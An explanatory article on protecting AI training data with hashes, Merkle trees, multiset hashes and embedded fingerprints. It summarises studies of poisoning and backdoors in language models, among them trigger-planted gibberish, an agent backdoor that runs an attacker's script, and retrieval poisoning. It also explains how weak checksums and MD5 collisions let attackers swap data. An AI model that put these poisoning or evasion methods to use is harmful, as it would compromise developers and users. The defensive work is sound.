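# Checking AI data for tampering with hashes and tracing its source with embedded fingerprints

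## How data gets tampered with, and what hashes and fingerprints can tell

In machine learning, tampering is any unauthorised change to the data an AI system is trained on or consults while it runs. It covers altering, adding, deleting, relabelling and reordering records. Poisoning means placing or altering data so that the resulting system behaves as an attacker wants. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. An intruder who flips a label in a stored file has tampered with the data even if no model ever behaves differently as a result. A misleading web page can poison a system even if a crawler copied it exactly and nobody altered the copy.

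Hashes and artificial fingerprints help against tampering. A hash, or digest, is a short fixed-length value that a program computes from data, and it changes unpredictably if any bit of the data changes. Someone who records a hash while the data is trusted (the reference hash) can compare the hashes of later copies against it. An artificial fingerprint is a mark that someone hides in the data to identify its source or the copy it belongs to. "Source" here means the supplier, website, contractor or account that the data came through, which may not be responsible for any tampering.

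### From collection to retrieval

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), a report by a European standards body, describes how training data moves through acquisition, curation, training, testing and deployment, after which new data is fed back for retraining. Different people can access the data at each stage.

Many people can tamper with data while it is being collected. Anyone who can post on a page that a crawler visits can add text to a future dataset. So can the page's owner, or someone who buys the domain and changes the content after a dataset has listed the address (split-view poisoning). Commercial suppliers and their staff can change the data they deliver. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" put text into public code repositories, the language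 model DeepSeek R1 was trained on it, and users could then get round the model's safety guardrails. Its source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the case rests on the attacker's own account.

Labelling and cleaning come next. Workers, often at a contractor, attach captions or categories. Engineers then remove duplicates, filter, convert formats and sometimes have another model rewrite the text. ETSI considers this processing the greatest opportunity for harmful changes, deliberate or mistaken, because the people doing it need write access to the raw data, and an outside firm may be doing it for several companies at once. Cleaning also complicates integrity checks because it legitimately changes a large share of the records. A hash taken before cleaning won't match the cleaned file, so someone has to record a new hash and what the cleaning did.

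Hashes are easiest to use on data in storage, because nobody has a good reason to alter it there. People who could still alter it include the storage provider's administrators, an intruder with stolen credentials and any colleague with write permission. ETSI notes that a company loses some visibility when it moves data to a cloud provider, though the large providers usually offer better security than a company would build for itself.

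During training, a program reads the records in batches. Whoever controls that program can skip, repeat or reorder records without changing the stored files. The held-out test data needs the same protection as the rest of the data, since an attacker who can edit it can hide the damage.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, so each example has more influence. Contractors, paid raters and customers may all contribute data. *PoisonForge* (2026) measured how ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, affected 12 models. On average, the planted behaviour appeared 38.8% of the time on targeted tasks and 0.47% of the time on unrelated ones. Scores on standard capability tests changed by less than one percentage point, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

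Finally, many systems look up documents at run time and add them to the model's input. Anyone who can edit that document collection can change the answers immediately, without training the model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack named PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question.

### Labels, additions, edits and accidents

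The types of tampering differ in the access they require and the evidence they leave. Changing a label leaves the picture or text intact, so a hash must cover the whole record; a hash of only the image file will still match after someone rewrites the caption. Injecting new records requires only the right to contribute, and every original record still matches its own hash afterwards. Detecting added or deleted records takes a hash over the complete list, or at least a trusted count. Reordering doesn't change the count, so detecting it requires the list hash. Modifying existing records requires write access to them, and the changed records no longer match their hashes.

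ETSI describes an injection campaign against a website that scans files for malware. Reports of one ransomware family rose, and investigators found many very similar files. Someone had submitted them without having to break into any system, apparently so that the site would classify them as malicious, although most would not run.

Many changes to data are accidental. Disks fail, uploads stop halfway, an image library re-encodes every photograph, or a faulty script shifts the captions by one row. A hash depends only on the bits, so a mismatch looks the same whether the cause was an accident or an attack. The two are distinguished mainly by the pattern of changes. Accidental damage tends to affect a contiguous block, or every file that went through one script, regardless of content. An attacker usually picks records that share a subject or phrase and leaves them well-formed. This is only a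 rule of thumb, because a labeller who misunderstands one category produces errors that look deliberate, and a careful attacker can imitate the damage from a faulty script.

### Why a few hundred records matter

The best evidence indicates that a small alteration to a large dataset can plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. This evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models of each size were trained on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes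 were also trained on half and double that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and repeated every configuration with three random seeds.

Each poisoned document began with the opening of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity is a score for how improbable a text is. Text was already visibly degraded at a rise of 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of all four sizes ended with a rise above 200.

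The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. This more than twentyfold dilution made little difference to the attack. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

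The study has substantial limits. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and the pretraining experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters. The team did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a language-switching backdoor, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also objects that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Banerjee and Aarne go further than the study supports when they take it to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models "of any size". Anthropic's own account adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting controlled text into the training set at all, rather than the number of documents needed.

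In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting text in web comments. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. At these rates, planted text would reach the final corpus from 0.13% of the pages an attacker tried. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try roughly 190,000, which is a large number but feasible with automated posting.

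Results differ on whether planted behaviour survives later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent working in a computer's command line downloads and runs an attacker's script when it meets the trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining text and kept all later training clean. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, their 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. They also tested the rare string with much less poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4% in a single training run. A run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so the differences at these levels are mostly noise around a small effect. The 2,500 documents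 contain about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the gibberish study, but they had far less effect here, where the behaviour was harder and the model had gone through clean post-training.

Studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a plain preference for one company over another, with no trigger, and found that larger models kept less of it after instruction tuning, with about 40% of the effect remaining at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million. Both findings may be right, since the planted behaviours differ, but both come from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The stage at which the poison enters may matter too. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a test in which clean preference training switched off a backdoor planted during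 fine-tuning, whereas the same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoor almost unchanged.

The proportion of poisoned data still matters for some attacks. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured general loss of quality on clean text and found that it grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore needs to poison a large share of the data. A backdoor may need only a few hundred records, which a developer who inspects a random sample of a large corpus will probably miss.

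### Three questions, and one that remains

If a model misbehaves and its developer suspects the data, comparing hashes will show whether the data has changed. This works only if someone took the reference hash before any tampering and the attacker could not overwrite it.

To find out where the data came from, the developer needs a signed manifest (a list of the files or records with their hashes), a provenance record that logs each handover and processing step, or an artificial fingerprint inside the data. A hash alone can't identify the source, because identical files have identical hashes no matter who delivered them.

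Even if a dataset passes every check, the training run may have used different data. Determining whether a model was trained on the dataset requires either a record that ties the training run to the data or a mark that survives training and can be detected in the finished model.

None of these mechanisms can show whether the data was sound to begin with. If Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents were already in the corpus when a developer computed the first hash, every later check would pass. A valid signature would show only that a known party had vouched for the poisoned file. Finding such poison requires inspecting the content or the model's behaviour.

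### Four things called a fingerprint

Writers on data security use "fingerprint" for at least four different objects, and a claim that holds for one is often false for another.

| What "fingerprint" may mean | How someone makes it | Effect of a slight edit, such as resizing an image | Term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A digest of the exact bits | Compute it from the file | Completely different value | Hash |
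| A similarity sketch | Compute it from coarse features of the picture | Same or nearly the same value | Perceptual hash |
| A feature vector | Run the record through a model that outputs a list of numbers | Usually a small shift | Feature fingerprint |
| An embedded mark | Alter the data so that it carries a hidden identifier | Still readable if the mark is robust enough | Artificial fingerprint |

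Only the embedded mark adds anything to the data. If two suppliers sell the same stock photograph, both copies have the same hash, perceptual hash and feature fingerprint, so only a mark can distinguish them. Someone must insert the mark before passing on the copy, and the reference hash must be computed afterwards because inserting the mark changes the hash.

### A running example

In an invented example, eight suppliers each deliver 131,072 image-caption records, making a dataset of 1,048,576. Someone alters 250 records from one supplier, which is about one in 4,200 of the whole dataset, or one in 524 of that supplier's records.

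The number 250 is an assumption chosen to match the language-model study, not a threshold for models that learn from images. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) attacked models that learn to match pictures with captions. An attack aimed at a single image reached its full effect with 35 poisoned samples. Backdoors triggered by a word needed 75 samples to pass 80% on the success measures, and those triggered by a sentence needed 250. A noisier dataset required more.

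Whether hashes can reveal an alteration depends on when it happens. If an intruder changes the 250 records in the developer's own storage, after the developer has hashed the delivery, exactly 250 record hashes will fail to match. All of them will belong to one supplier, even though that supplier did nothing wrong. If the intruder changes the records before delivery, all 1,048,576 hashes will match.

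## How a hash detects a change and a hash tree locates it

SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, turns an input of any length into a 256-bit (32-byte) value. The same input always gives the same value, and anyone can compute it without a secret. The SHA-256 value of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal. Capitalising the first letter changes only one bit of the input, but the value then begins 185f8db3.

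SHA-256 pads the input with a marker bit, some zeros and the input's length, then cuts it into blocks of 512 bits. A compression function mixes the first block into a fixed 256-bit starting value in 64 steps. The result becomes the starting value for the next block, and the value after the last block is the hash.

### What an attacker would have to find

There are more possible inputs than 256-bit values, so some inputs must share a hash. The function is secure only if nobody can find such inputs. *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards institute NIST, lists three properties a hash function needs and the strength of each.

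| Property | What must be infeasible | Who would want to do it | Attempts needed for SHA-256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preimage resistance | Finding an input that has a given hash | Someone who knows only a published hash and wants a file that fits it | About 2²⁵⁶ |
| Second-preimage resistance | Finding a different input with the same hash as a given input | An intruder replacing a stored file after the developer has hashed it | About 2²⁵⁶ for a short file, 2²²² for a terabyte |
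| Collision resistance | Finding any two different inputs with the same hash | A supplier who prepares both a clean and a poisoned version | About 2¹²⁸ |

Finding a collision takes less work because the attacker may choose both inputs. A collection of n hashes contains about n²/2 pairs, so a match becomes likely after roughly 2¹²⁸ hashes. A billion machines, each computing a trillion hashes a second, would need about 11 billion years to compute that many. Finding a second preimage takes less work for long files because every block produces an intermediate value that an attacker can try to match.

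Cryptanalysts measure SHA-256's safety margin by attacking versions with fewer steps. Wain (2026), in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding*, found inputs that produce chosen 19-step hashes in a median of 19.5 seconds on one processor core, after building a lookup table. Adding one step increased the time to 191 hours on a ten-core computer. Theoretical preimage attacks reach 47 steps but need at least 2²⁴⁰ evaluations. For collisions, *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (2024) reached 38 steps in a relaxed version of the problem where the attacker chooses the starting value. None of these attacks threatens the full 64 steps.

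### Why CRC32, MD5 and SHA-1 are not enough

A checksum such as CRC32 looks like a short hash. To compute it, a program treats the file as one long polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and keeps the 32-bit remainder. CRC32 is good at catching accidental changes. It detects every error confined to 32 consecutive bits, and it misses random damage about once in 4.3 billion cases.

An attacker can alter a file and keep its CRC32 checksum the same. The checksum is a remainder that depends linearly on the input bits, so anyone can calculate, in a fraction of a second, which four bytes to write into the altered file to restore the old value. In an image, the four bytes fit in a spare metadata field. CRC32 is also too short to identify records. The 1,048,576 records in the running example form about 550 billion pairs, and around 128 of those pairs would share a CRC32 value by chance. With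 SHA-256, the expected number is about 2⁻²¹⁷.

MD5 and SHA-1 are older cryptographic hashes that are no longer collision-resistant. Researchers published MD5 collisions in 2004, and an ordinary laptop can now produce one in seconds. For SHA-1, NIST accepted a method by the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang that needed about 2⁶³ operations instead of the ideal 2⁸⁰, and researchers have since computed collisions. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

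A dishonest supplier could use a collision to build two archives with the same MD5 value, one clean and one with poisoned records. The collision method adds meaningless bytes to both, but these are easy to hide in a compressed file. The developer inspects the clean archive and records its MD5 value. Later the supplier, or an accomplice with access to the storage, swaps in the poisoned archive, and the check still passes. NIST's warning about SHA-1 concerned a similar situation, in which one party prepares a message for another to sign.

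To replace someone else's file without changing its hash, an intruder needs a second preimage, which is a different file with the same hash. Nobody has a practical method for finding one for MD5 or SHA-1, so an old MD5 value from an honest publisher still has some use, though there's no reason to choose MD5 for a new dataset. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, observed that training data rarely came with more than an MD5 hash on a website. The website is probably a weaker point than MD5 itself, since an intruder who can replace the file can often replace the hash next to it, even if that hash is SHA-256.

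### Keyed hashes

A keyed hash prevents an intruder from simply computing a new value for the altered file, because the computation requires a secret key. The standard construction is HMAC:

HMAC(K, m) = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ m))

Here H is the hash function, m is the data, ‖ joins two byte strings, and K₁ and K₂ are two padded variants of the key K. Hashing the key and the data only once, as H(K ‖ m), would be unsafe with SHA-256. SHA-256 outputs its internal value after the last block, so an attacker could continue hashing from that value and compute a valid hash for the same data with extra records at the end. The outer hash in HMAC prevents this attack.

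Anyone who can check an HMAC holds the key, so they can also forge one. HMAC therefore suits a developer who wants to protect stored data from people without the key, but settling a dispute with a supplier who shares the key requires a digital signature.

A separate HMAC on each record also leaves the dataset open to replay. An attacker who kept an old value and its HMAC can put both back, and the pair will still verify. *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking* (Clarke, Devadas and colleagues, 2003) explains this problem for computer memory. If a developer corrected a wrong label in March, an intruder with a backup from February could restore the error. To prevent this, the developer needs one up-to-date value that covers the whole dataset, stored where the intruder can't overwrite it.

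### Agreeing on the bytes

Two files can hold the same data but have different hashes. Unicode has two ways to encode é, Windows and Linux programs often end lines differently, and two programs may write the fields of a JSON record in a different order. Saving a PNG image at another compression level changes the file but not its pixels. So before computing the first hash, a developer has to choose a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing the data as bytes. It fixes the text encoding, the file format, the field order and, for any hash over the whole dataset, the record order.

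The developer also has to decide whether to hash a file's bytes or the data decoded from them. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes the decoded pixels of an image rather than the compressed file, so lossless recompression causes no false alarm. However, this hash ignores everything else in the file. It also depends on the decoder, since two JPEG libraries can produce slightly different pixels from the same file.

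The canonical form must show where each field ends. If a program simply joins the identifier and the label, record 31 with label 2 and record 3 with label 12 both become "312". Writing the length of each field in front of it removes the ambiguity.

The developer chooses how much data each hash covers. VAMP, a system by Stokes and colleagues, can hash a whole file, fixed-length chunks or the small batches that a training program reads. Developers often find the best batch size by trial and error, so hashing by batch requires a set of hashes for every size they might try. Hashing each record separately avoids this but requires storing more hashes.

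### Binding each label to its record

Many datasets keep images or recordings in one folder and their labels in a separate table, so a hash of the folder alone won't detect changes to the labels.

Dahme (2025) measured how much damage such a change can do in *Poisoned Acoustics*. The dataset contained about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, and 84% of them were cars. Dahme changed 48 training labels from truck to car. The classifiers from three training runs on the changed data labelled 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Dahme didn't alter the audio files, so all their hashes would still have matched.

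Dahme describes this as poisoning 0.5% of the data, which makes the attack sound more efficient than it was. The training set had only about 182 trucks, so the 48 changes mislabelled 26% of them. The paper also reports runs with 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training set supposedly contained, so at least one of these counts is wrong. The argument for hashing labels doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

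To cover the labels, Dahme computes one hash for each record i, called a leaf:

ℓᵢ = SHA-256(idᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ hᵢʷᵃᵛ ‖ hᵢᶠᵉᵃᵗ)

The inputs are the record's identifier, its label y, the hash of the audio file and the hash of its spectrogram. The classifier learns from the spectrogram, which shows how the sound's frequencies change over time. A new label changes the leaf, and swapping the labels of two records changes both leaves. Including the spectrogram's hash makes it possible to detect another attack that Dahme tried, which stamps a white square on the spectrogram and leaves the audio file unchanged. A developer who keeps the four inputs as well as the leaf can see which input changed. The formula shows no separators or field lengths, so anyone adopting it should add them.

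Dahme tested the attack far more thoroughly than the defence. The paper reports one result for the defence, in which a program compares a poisoned manifest with the trusted hash and aborts, but no timings or attempts to evade the check. The properties of SHA-256 already imply that a changed label produces a different leaf. A harder problem is that the scheme computes the leaves after it generates the spectrograms, so if an annotation contractor had already changed a label, the leaf would include the wrong label. Dahme proposes that every stage also sign its output, which would protect the labels after the contractor signs them but not before.

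Other designs put different fields in the leaf. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hashes the record and label together with the source, the licence and a digest of the preprocessing. *OVIG* (2026) includes the record's position. Gan and Ghodsi describe a digest computed on the raw data, with the label stored beside it, so a changed label would go unnoticed if the design works as described.

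### Building a Merkle tree

A single hash over a whole dataset reveals that something changed but not where. A list of record hashes shows where, but for the running example it takes up 34 megabytes, all of which the developer has to protect. A Merkle tree lets the developer find the changed record while protecting only 32 bytes. With four records, a program builds the tree as follows:

1. It hashes each record in canonical form to get the leaves h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
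2. It joins neighbouring leaves and hashes each pair, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄).
3. It joins and hashes those two results to get the root, H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄).

If someone alters record 3, then h₃, h₃₄ and the root change, and every other hash stays the same.

A careful implementation adds one prefix to the data when it hashes a leaf and a different prefix when it hashes a pair. Otherwise an attacker could present the 64 bytes of h₁ ‖ h₂ as a record. The program must also handle rows with an odd number of hashes. Gan and Ghodsi add a padding node. Some software has repeated the last hash instead, which gives the lists (a, b, c) and (a, b, c, c) the same root and lets an attacker duplicate a record unnoticed. Storing the number of records with the root makes the duplication detectable.

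The running example has 1,048,576 records, which is 2²⁰, so the program reaches the root after 20 rounds of pairing. The full tree contains 2,097,151 hashes and takes up 67 megabytes. Only the root needs protection, for instance with a signature, because anyone can check the rest of the tree against it. If the developer sorts the records by supplier, each supplier's 131,072 records form a complete subtree, and the eight subtree roots lie three levels below the top.

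The tree also allows a short proof that a record belongs to the dataset. For record 3 of the small tree, the proof is h₄ and h₁₂. A verifier hashes the record, combines that hash with h₄ and then with h₁₂, and compares the result with the trusted root. In the running example, an inclusion proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The first 17 lead up to the supplier's subtree root and the last three to the root of the dataset. To pass off an altered record, an attacker would have to find two inputs with the same hash somewhere along the path.

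A proof can leak information about a neighbouring record. If that record is a short caption, someone can hash likely captions until one matches the leaf in the proof. The commitment scheme in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) includes a nonce, a random value that the committing party keeps private. With a nonce in each leaf, someone would have to guess the nonce as well as the caption.

### Finding the altered record

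Suppose an intruder alters one stored record. The developer builds a new tree from the current files and compares it with the old one. The roots differ, so the developer compares the two hashes below the new root with those below the old one. One pair matches, so that half of the dataset is unchanged, and the developer continues searching in the other half. After 20 such steps, the developer reaches the altered record.

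When the intruder alters 250 records from one supplier, the search splits into several branches. It takes at most about 5,000 comparisons if the records are scattered and about 500 if they are adjacent. Comparisons at the first three levels identify that supplier's subtree.

The 20 steps don't include building the new tree, which requires reading and hashing every record. *VeriX-Anon* (2026), which describes a system for checking outsourced data anonymisation, likewise distinguishes a short proof for one element from the slower verification of a whole tree. The search helps most when two organisations hold copies of a dataset, because they can find the differences by exchanging a few hashes instead of the data.

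Insertions and deletions make the search much less useful. If someone deletes record 5, all later records move up one place, and almost every leaf differs from the old leaf in the same position. The developer has to match the leaves by identifier or value instead. Keeping a separate tree for each supplier limits the disruption to one supplier's data.

### Datasets that are shuffled or extended

Training programs usually shuffle the records, whereas a Merkle root depends on their order. A program that receives shuffled records would have to keep track of each one's position to rebuild the tree. A multiset hash avoids this by giving the same value for the same records in any order. (A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but repeats count.)

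Clarke and colleagues introduced these functions and defined them so that anyone who has the hashes of two collections can compute the hash of the combined collection without rereading the records. If a ninth supplier joins the running example, the developer hashes only the new records and adds the result to the existing value.

The obvious way to build such a function, hashing every record and combining the results with XOR, is insecure. XOR compares two values bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, so a record that appears twice cancels itself out, and an attacker can add any record twice without changing the result. XOR is also linear, so an attacker with a few hundred candidate records can solve a system of equations to find a selection whose hashes combine to the value needed.

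Clarke and colleagues gave four safer constructions. Their XOR version also uses a secret key, a random number and a count of the records, but it is secure only when the original collection contains no repeats. Replacing XOR with addition modulo a large number allows repeats but still requires the key. Of the two constructions that need no key, one multiplies values in a finite field, which is slow, and the other adds vectors, which is faster but requires much longer hashes.

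Sentry uses vector addition to check data while a model trains. Each batch may mix records from several suppliers, so the program keeps a running sum for each supplier. Once it has read the whole dataset, it checks each sum against the value that the supplier signed. A mismatch shows whose data changed but not which record, and it appears only after a full pass of training on the data. Sentry's digests are 64 bytes long, only twice the length of a SHA-256 value, which looks short given the length that Clarke and colleagues say vector addition requires.

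*PAL\*M* (2026) uses a multiset hash inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose memory may be too small to hold the dataset. The hash lets the enclave read the records in any order and still confirm that they are the ones someone committed to.

Because a multiset hash ignores order, it can't detect an attack that works by reordering records. A program can fix this by hashing each item together with its position in the list, as *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (2016) describes. It also has to hash each image and its caption as one item, because if it adds them to the sum separately, swapping two captions leaves the total unchanged.

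### What a match proves

If two SHA-256 values match, the developer can treat the hashed bytes as identical at the time the program read them. Anything that the canonical form leaves out may have changed, and someone may alter a file between the check and its use. Sentry shortens the time available for such a change by hashing the data after it reaches the memory of the graphics processor that will train the model.

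A match does not show that the data was accurate or safe when someone took the reference hash. In Dahme's scheme, even correcting a label that was wrong from the start would cause a mismatch. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* states that intact records do not show that the training was done correctly.

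## Periodic checks: when to verify, how much, and what to do on a mismatch

A developer who has recorded a reference hash still has to decide when to check the data against it. One check is rarely enough, because people may store the data for months, clean it in several steps and copy it to other machines before a model trains on it.

### When to check

When a supplier delivers data, the developer hashes every file and compares the results with the supplier's list. A mismatch at this point is easy to fix, since the supplier can send the data again. If everything matches, the developer keeps the hashes as the reference for later checks. The developer should finish any inspection of the content before doing so.

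Stored data needs checking on a schedule even if nobody is using it. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues point out that people rarely read most of a large archive, so an owner who discovers damage only when opening a file may be too late to recover the data. They add that a storage provider may hide a loss to protect its reputation.

The interval between checks should be shorter than the time the developer keeps backups. If backups are kept for 30 days and checks run every 90, altered data can replace the last clean backup before anyone notices. Frequent checks also narrow down when a change happened, which leaves fewer days of access logs to search.

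Immediately before a training run, the developer should check the whole dataset again, regardless of when the last scheduled check took place. Fixing the data then delays the run, but fixing it afterwards may mean retraining the model. The check has to cover the files the training program will read. Teams often convert text into tokens, pack the tokens into larger files and copy those files to disks near the processors. A hash of the original archive doesn't cover any of these later versions.

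For each transformation, the developer needs to verify the input, run the program, hash the output, and record both hashes with the program's version and settings. If deduplication removes 48,576 records from the running example, the remaining 1,000,000 form a new dataset with its own reference hash.

When a step always produces the same output from the same input, a second machine can repeat it and compare hashes, which would reveal interference during processing. This doesn't work if a language model rewrites the text with some randomness. In that case, the developer has to hash the output promptly and restrict who can access it until then.

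### The gap between checking and reading

If a developer finishes a full check at nine o'clock and starts training at ten, an intruder who can write to the storage has an hour to replace the 250 records. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It is often much longer than an hour, because a large training run reads its data over days or weeks. The intruder can also restore the original records once the program has read the altered ones, so that a check after the run passes too.

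The training program can close the gap by hashing the data as it reads it. It loads a record into memory, hashes those bytes, compares the result with the reference hash and passes the same bytes to the model. It must not reread the file after the comparison, since the file may have changed.

Checking each record as the program loads it for training requires no extra reading from storage. The check still works on shuffled data if the program looks up each reference hash by the record's identifier. If a record fails, the program can stop before the model learns from it. Gan and Ghodsi's running sums reveal a mismatch only at the end of a full pass, but they require far fewer reference values.

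The reference hashes also need protection during the run. In the running example, the program can load the 34-megabyte list once, check it against a trusted Merkle root and keep it in memory.

A simpler option is to copy the data to read-only storage, check the copy and train from it. However, an administrator who can lift the restriction could still change the data after the check. Neither method helps against an attacker who controls the training program, since the program could skip the check or train the model on different data.

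### How many records to check

Hashing every record reveals any change to the records on the reference list. Hashing a random sample takes less time but may miss all the altered records.

Suppose that t of the N stored records have changed and the developer checks n different records at random. The first one is unaltered with probability (N − t)/N. If it is, N − 1 records remain, of which N − t − 1 are unaltered, so the second is unaltered with probability (N − t − 1)/(N − 1). The product of n such fractions is the chance of missing every altered record. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

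P = 1 − (N − t)/N × (N − t − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − t − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

When the sample is a small part of the dataset, the fractions are nearly equal, and a simpler formula comes close:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − t/N)ⁿ

In the running example, N is 1,048,576 and t is 250. A sample of 10,000 records has about a 91% chance of including at least one altered record, and a sample of about 19,000 has a 99% chance.

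| Records sampled | Chance of detection if 1 record has changed | If 250 have changed | If 1% (10,486) have changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 460 | 0.04% | 10% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 91% | Over 99.99% |
| 19,000 | 1.8% | 99% | Over 99.99% |
| All 1,048,576 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The necessary sample size depends on the share of records that changed and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. For a 99% chance of including at least one changed record, it is roughly 4.6 divided by that share. If an attacker needs about 250 records to plant a backdoor however large the dataset is, as Souly and colleagues' results suggest, the sample has to grow in proportion to the dataset.

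Sampling on different days raises the chance of detecting tampering. Two independent samples of 10,000 have a 99.2% chance of including at least one of the 250 altered records, if the alteration is in place on both days. The developer must choose the records unpredictably each time, because an intruder who knows which records will be checked can avoid altering them or restore them before the check.

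A developer who picks records from the reference list and looks them up in storage will miss injected records, which aren't on the list. Picking records from storage and looking them up on the list will miss deletions. Comparing all the identifiers in storage with all those on the list catches both, and doesn't require hashing the records' contents.

Sampling becomes less reliable when one hash covers many records. Suppose the running example consists of 1,024 files of 1,024 records, each file from a single supplier. If the 250 altered records are scattered across one supplier's 128 files, about 110 of those files are altered, and a random sample of 40 files from the full set has a 99% chance of including at least one. If an intruder puts all 250 alterations in one file, a sample of the same size has a 4% chance of including that file.

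### What a full pass costs

Ateniese and colleagues timed their checking scheme on a 64-megabyte file. Checking the whole file took 1.8 seconds, or about 36 megabytes a second, and checking a sample took 0.4 seconds. If the records in the running example average 100 kilobytes, the dataset is 105 gigabytes, and a full check at that speed would take 49 minutes.

This estimate is pessimistic because the measurement is well over a decade old and the scheme does more arithmetic per byte than SHA-256. A current processor core should compute SHA-256 at 500 megabytes a second or more, and at that speed the same pass would take three and a half minutes. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' study trained on about 260 billion tokens, or around a terabyte of text at four bytes per token. One core could hash all of it in about 35 minutes, a trivial amount of work compared with training the model.

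Checking a petabyte of video would take one core 23 days, or 64 cores nearly nine hours if the storage could deliver 32 gigabytes a second. With 64 cores, reading the data is likely to be the bottleneck. Ateniese and colleagues also found that disk speed, rather than the cryptography, limited performance in their experiments.

For most datasets, there's little reason to rely on sampling before a training run. Sampling makes more sense between runs, for very large archives and for data on someone else's servers, where the developer may have to pay for every gigabyte retrieved.

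### Checking remote data without downloading it

A developer who keeps data with an outside host can't confirm that the host still has it just by asking for a hash of each file, because a dishonest host could compute the hashes once, delete the data and keep sending the same answers. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) introduced a way to check that the host still has the data without retrieving it.

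The owner divides the file into blocks and uses a secret key to compute a tag for each one, then uploads the blocks and tags to a host and keeps only a small, fixed amount of information. To run a check, the owner sends a random challenge that selects some of the blocks. The host combines those blocks and their tags into one short proof, which the owner can verify without seeing the blocks. This works because anyone can merge the tags of two blocks into a valid tag for the blocks' sum. The challenge and the proof are each slightly longer than 1,000 bits, however large the file is. The owner can repeat the check as often as necessary.

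In a well-known example, a host has corrupted 100 of a file's 10,000 blocks. The owner can detect this with a probability above 99% by checking 460 blocks chosen at random. The chance that all 460 are intact is about 0.99 to the power of 460, which is just under 0.01.

This small sample suits the problem Ateniese and colleagues address, because a host that discards data to save money has to discard a lot of it to gain anything. But someone planting a backdoor needs to change far less data. If each block held one record of the running example, checking 460 blocks would find at least one of the 250 altered records only 10% of the time.

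Spot checks miss small changes, so Ateniese and colleagues add an error-correcting code to repair them. In one configuration, the owner adds 12 check blocks to each group of 128 data blocks, which takes about 9% more storage. The owner can restore a group if at most 12 of its 140 blocks are corrupt. The owner encrypts and shuffles the check blocks so that the host can't tell which blocks belong to the same group and concentrate the damage there. In a simulation where the owner checked 1,137 of a file's 140,000 blocks, an attacker had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing permanent damage without detection, however many blocks the attacker deleted.

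The repair happens only if the owner's software verifies each block as it reads it and treats any block that fails as missing. A training program that reads the file directly would still learn from the altered records. A host could also pass every audit with the original data while sending altered records to the training program, so the program has to check what it receives.

### What common tools check by default

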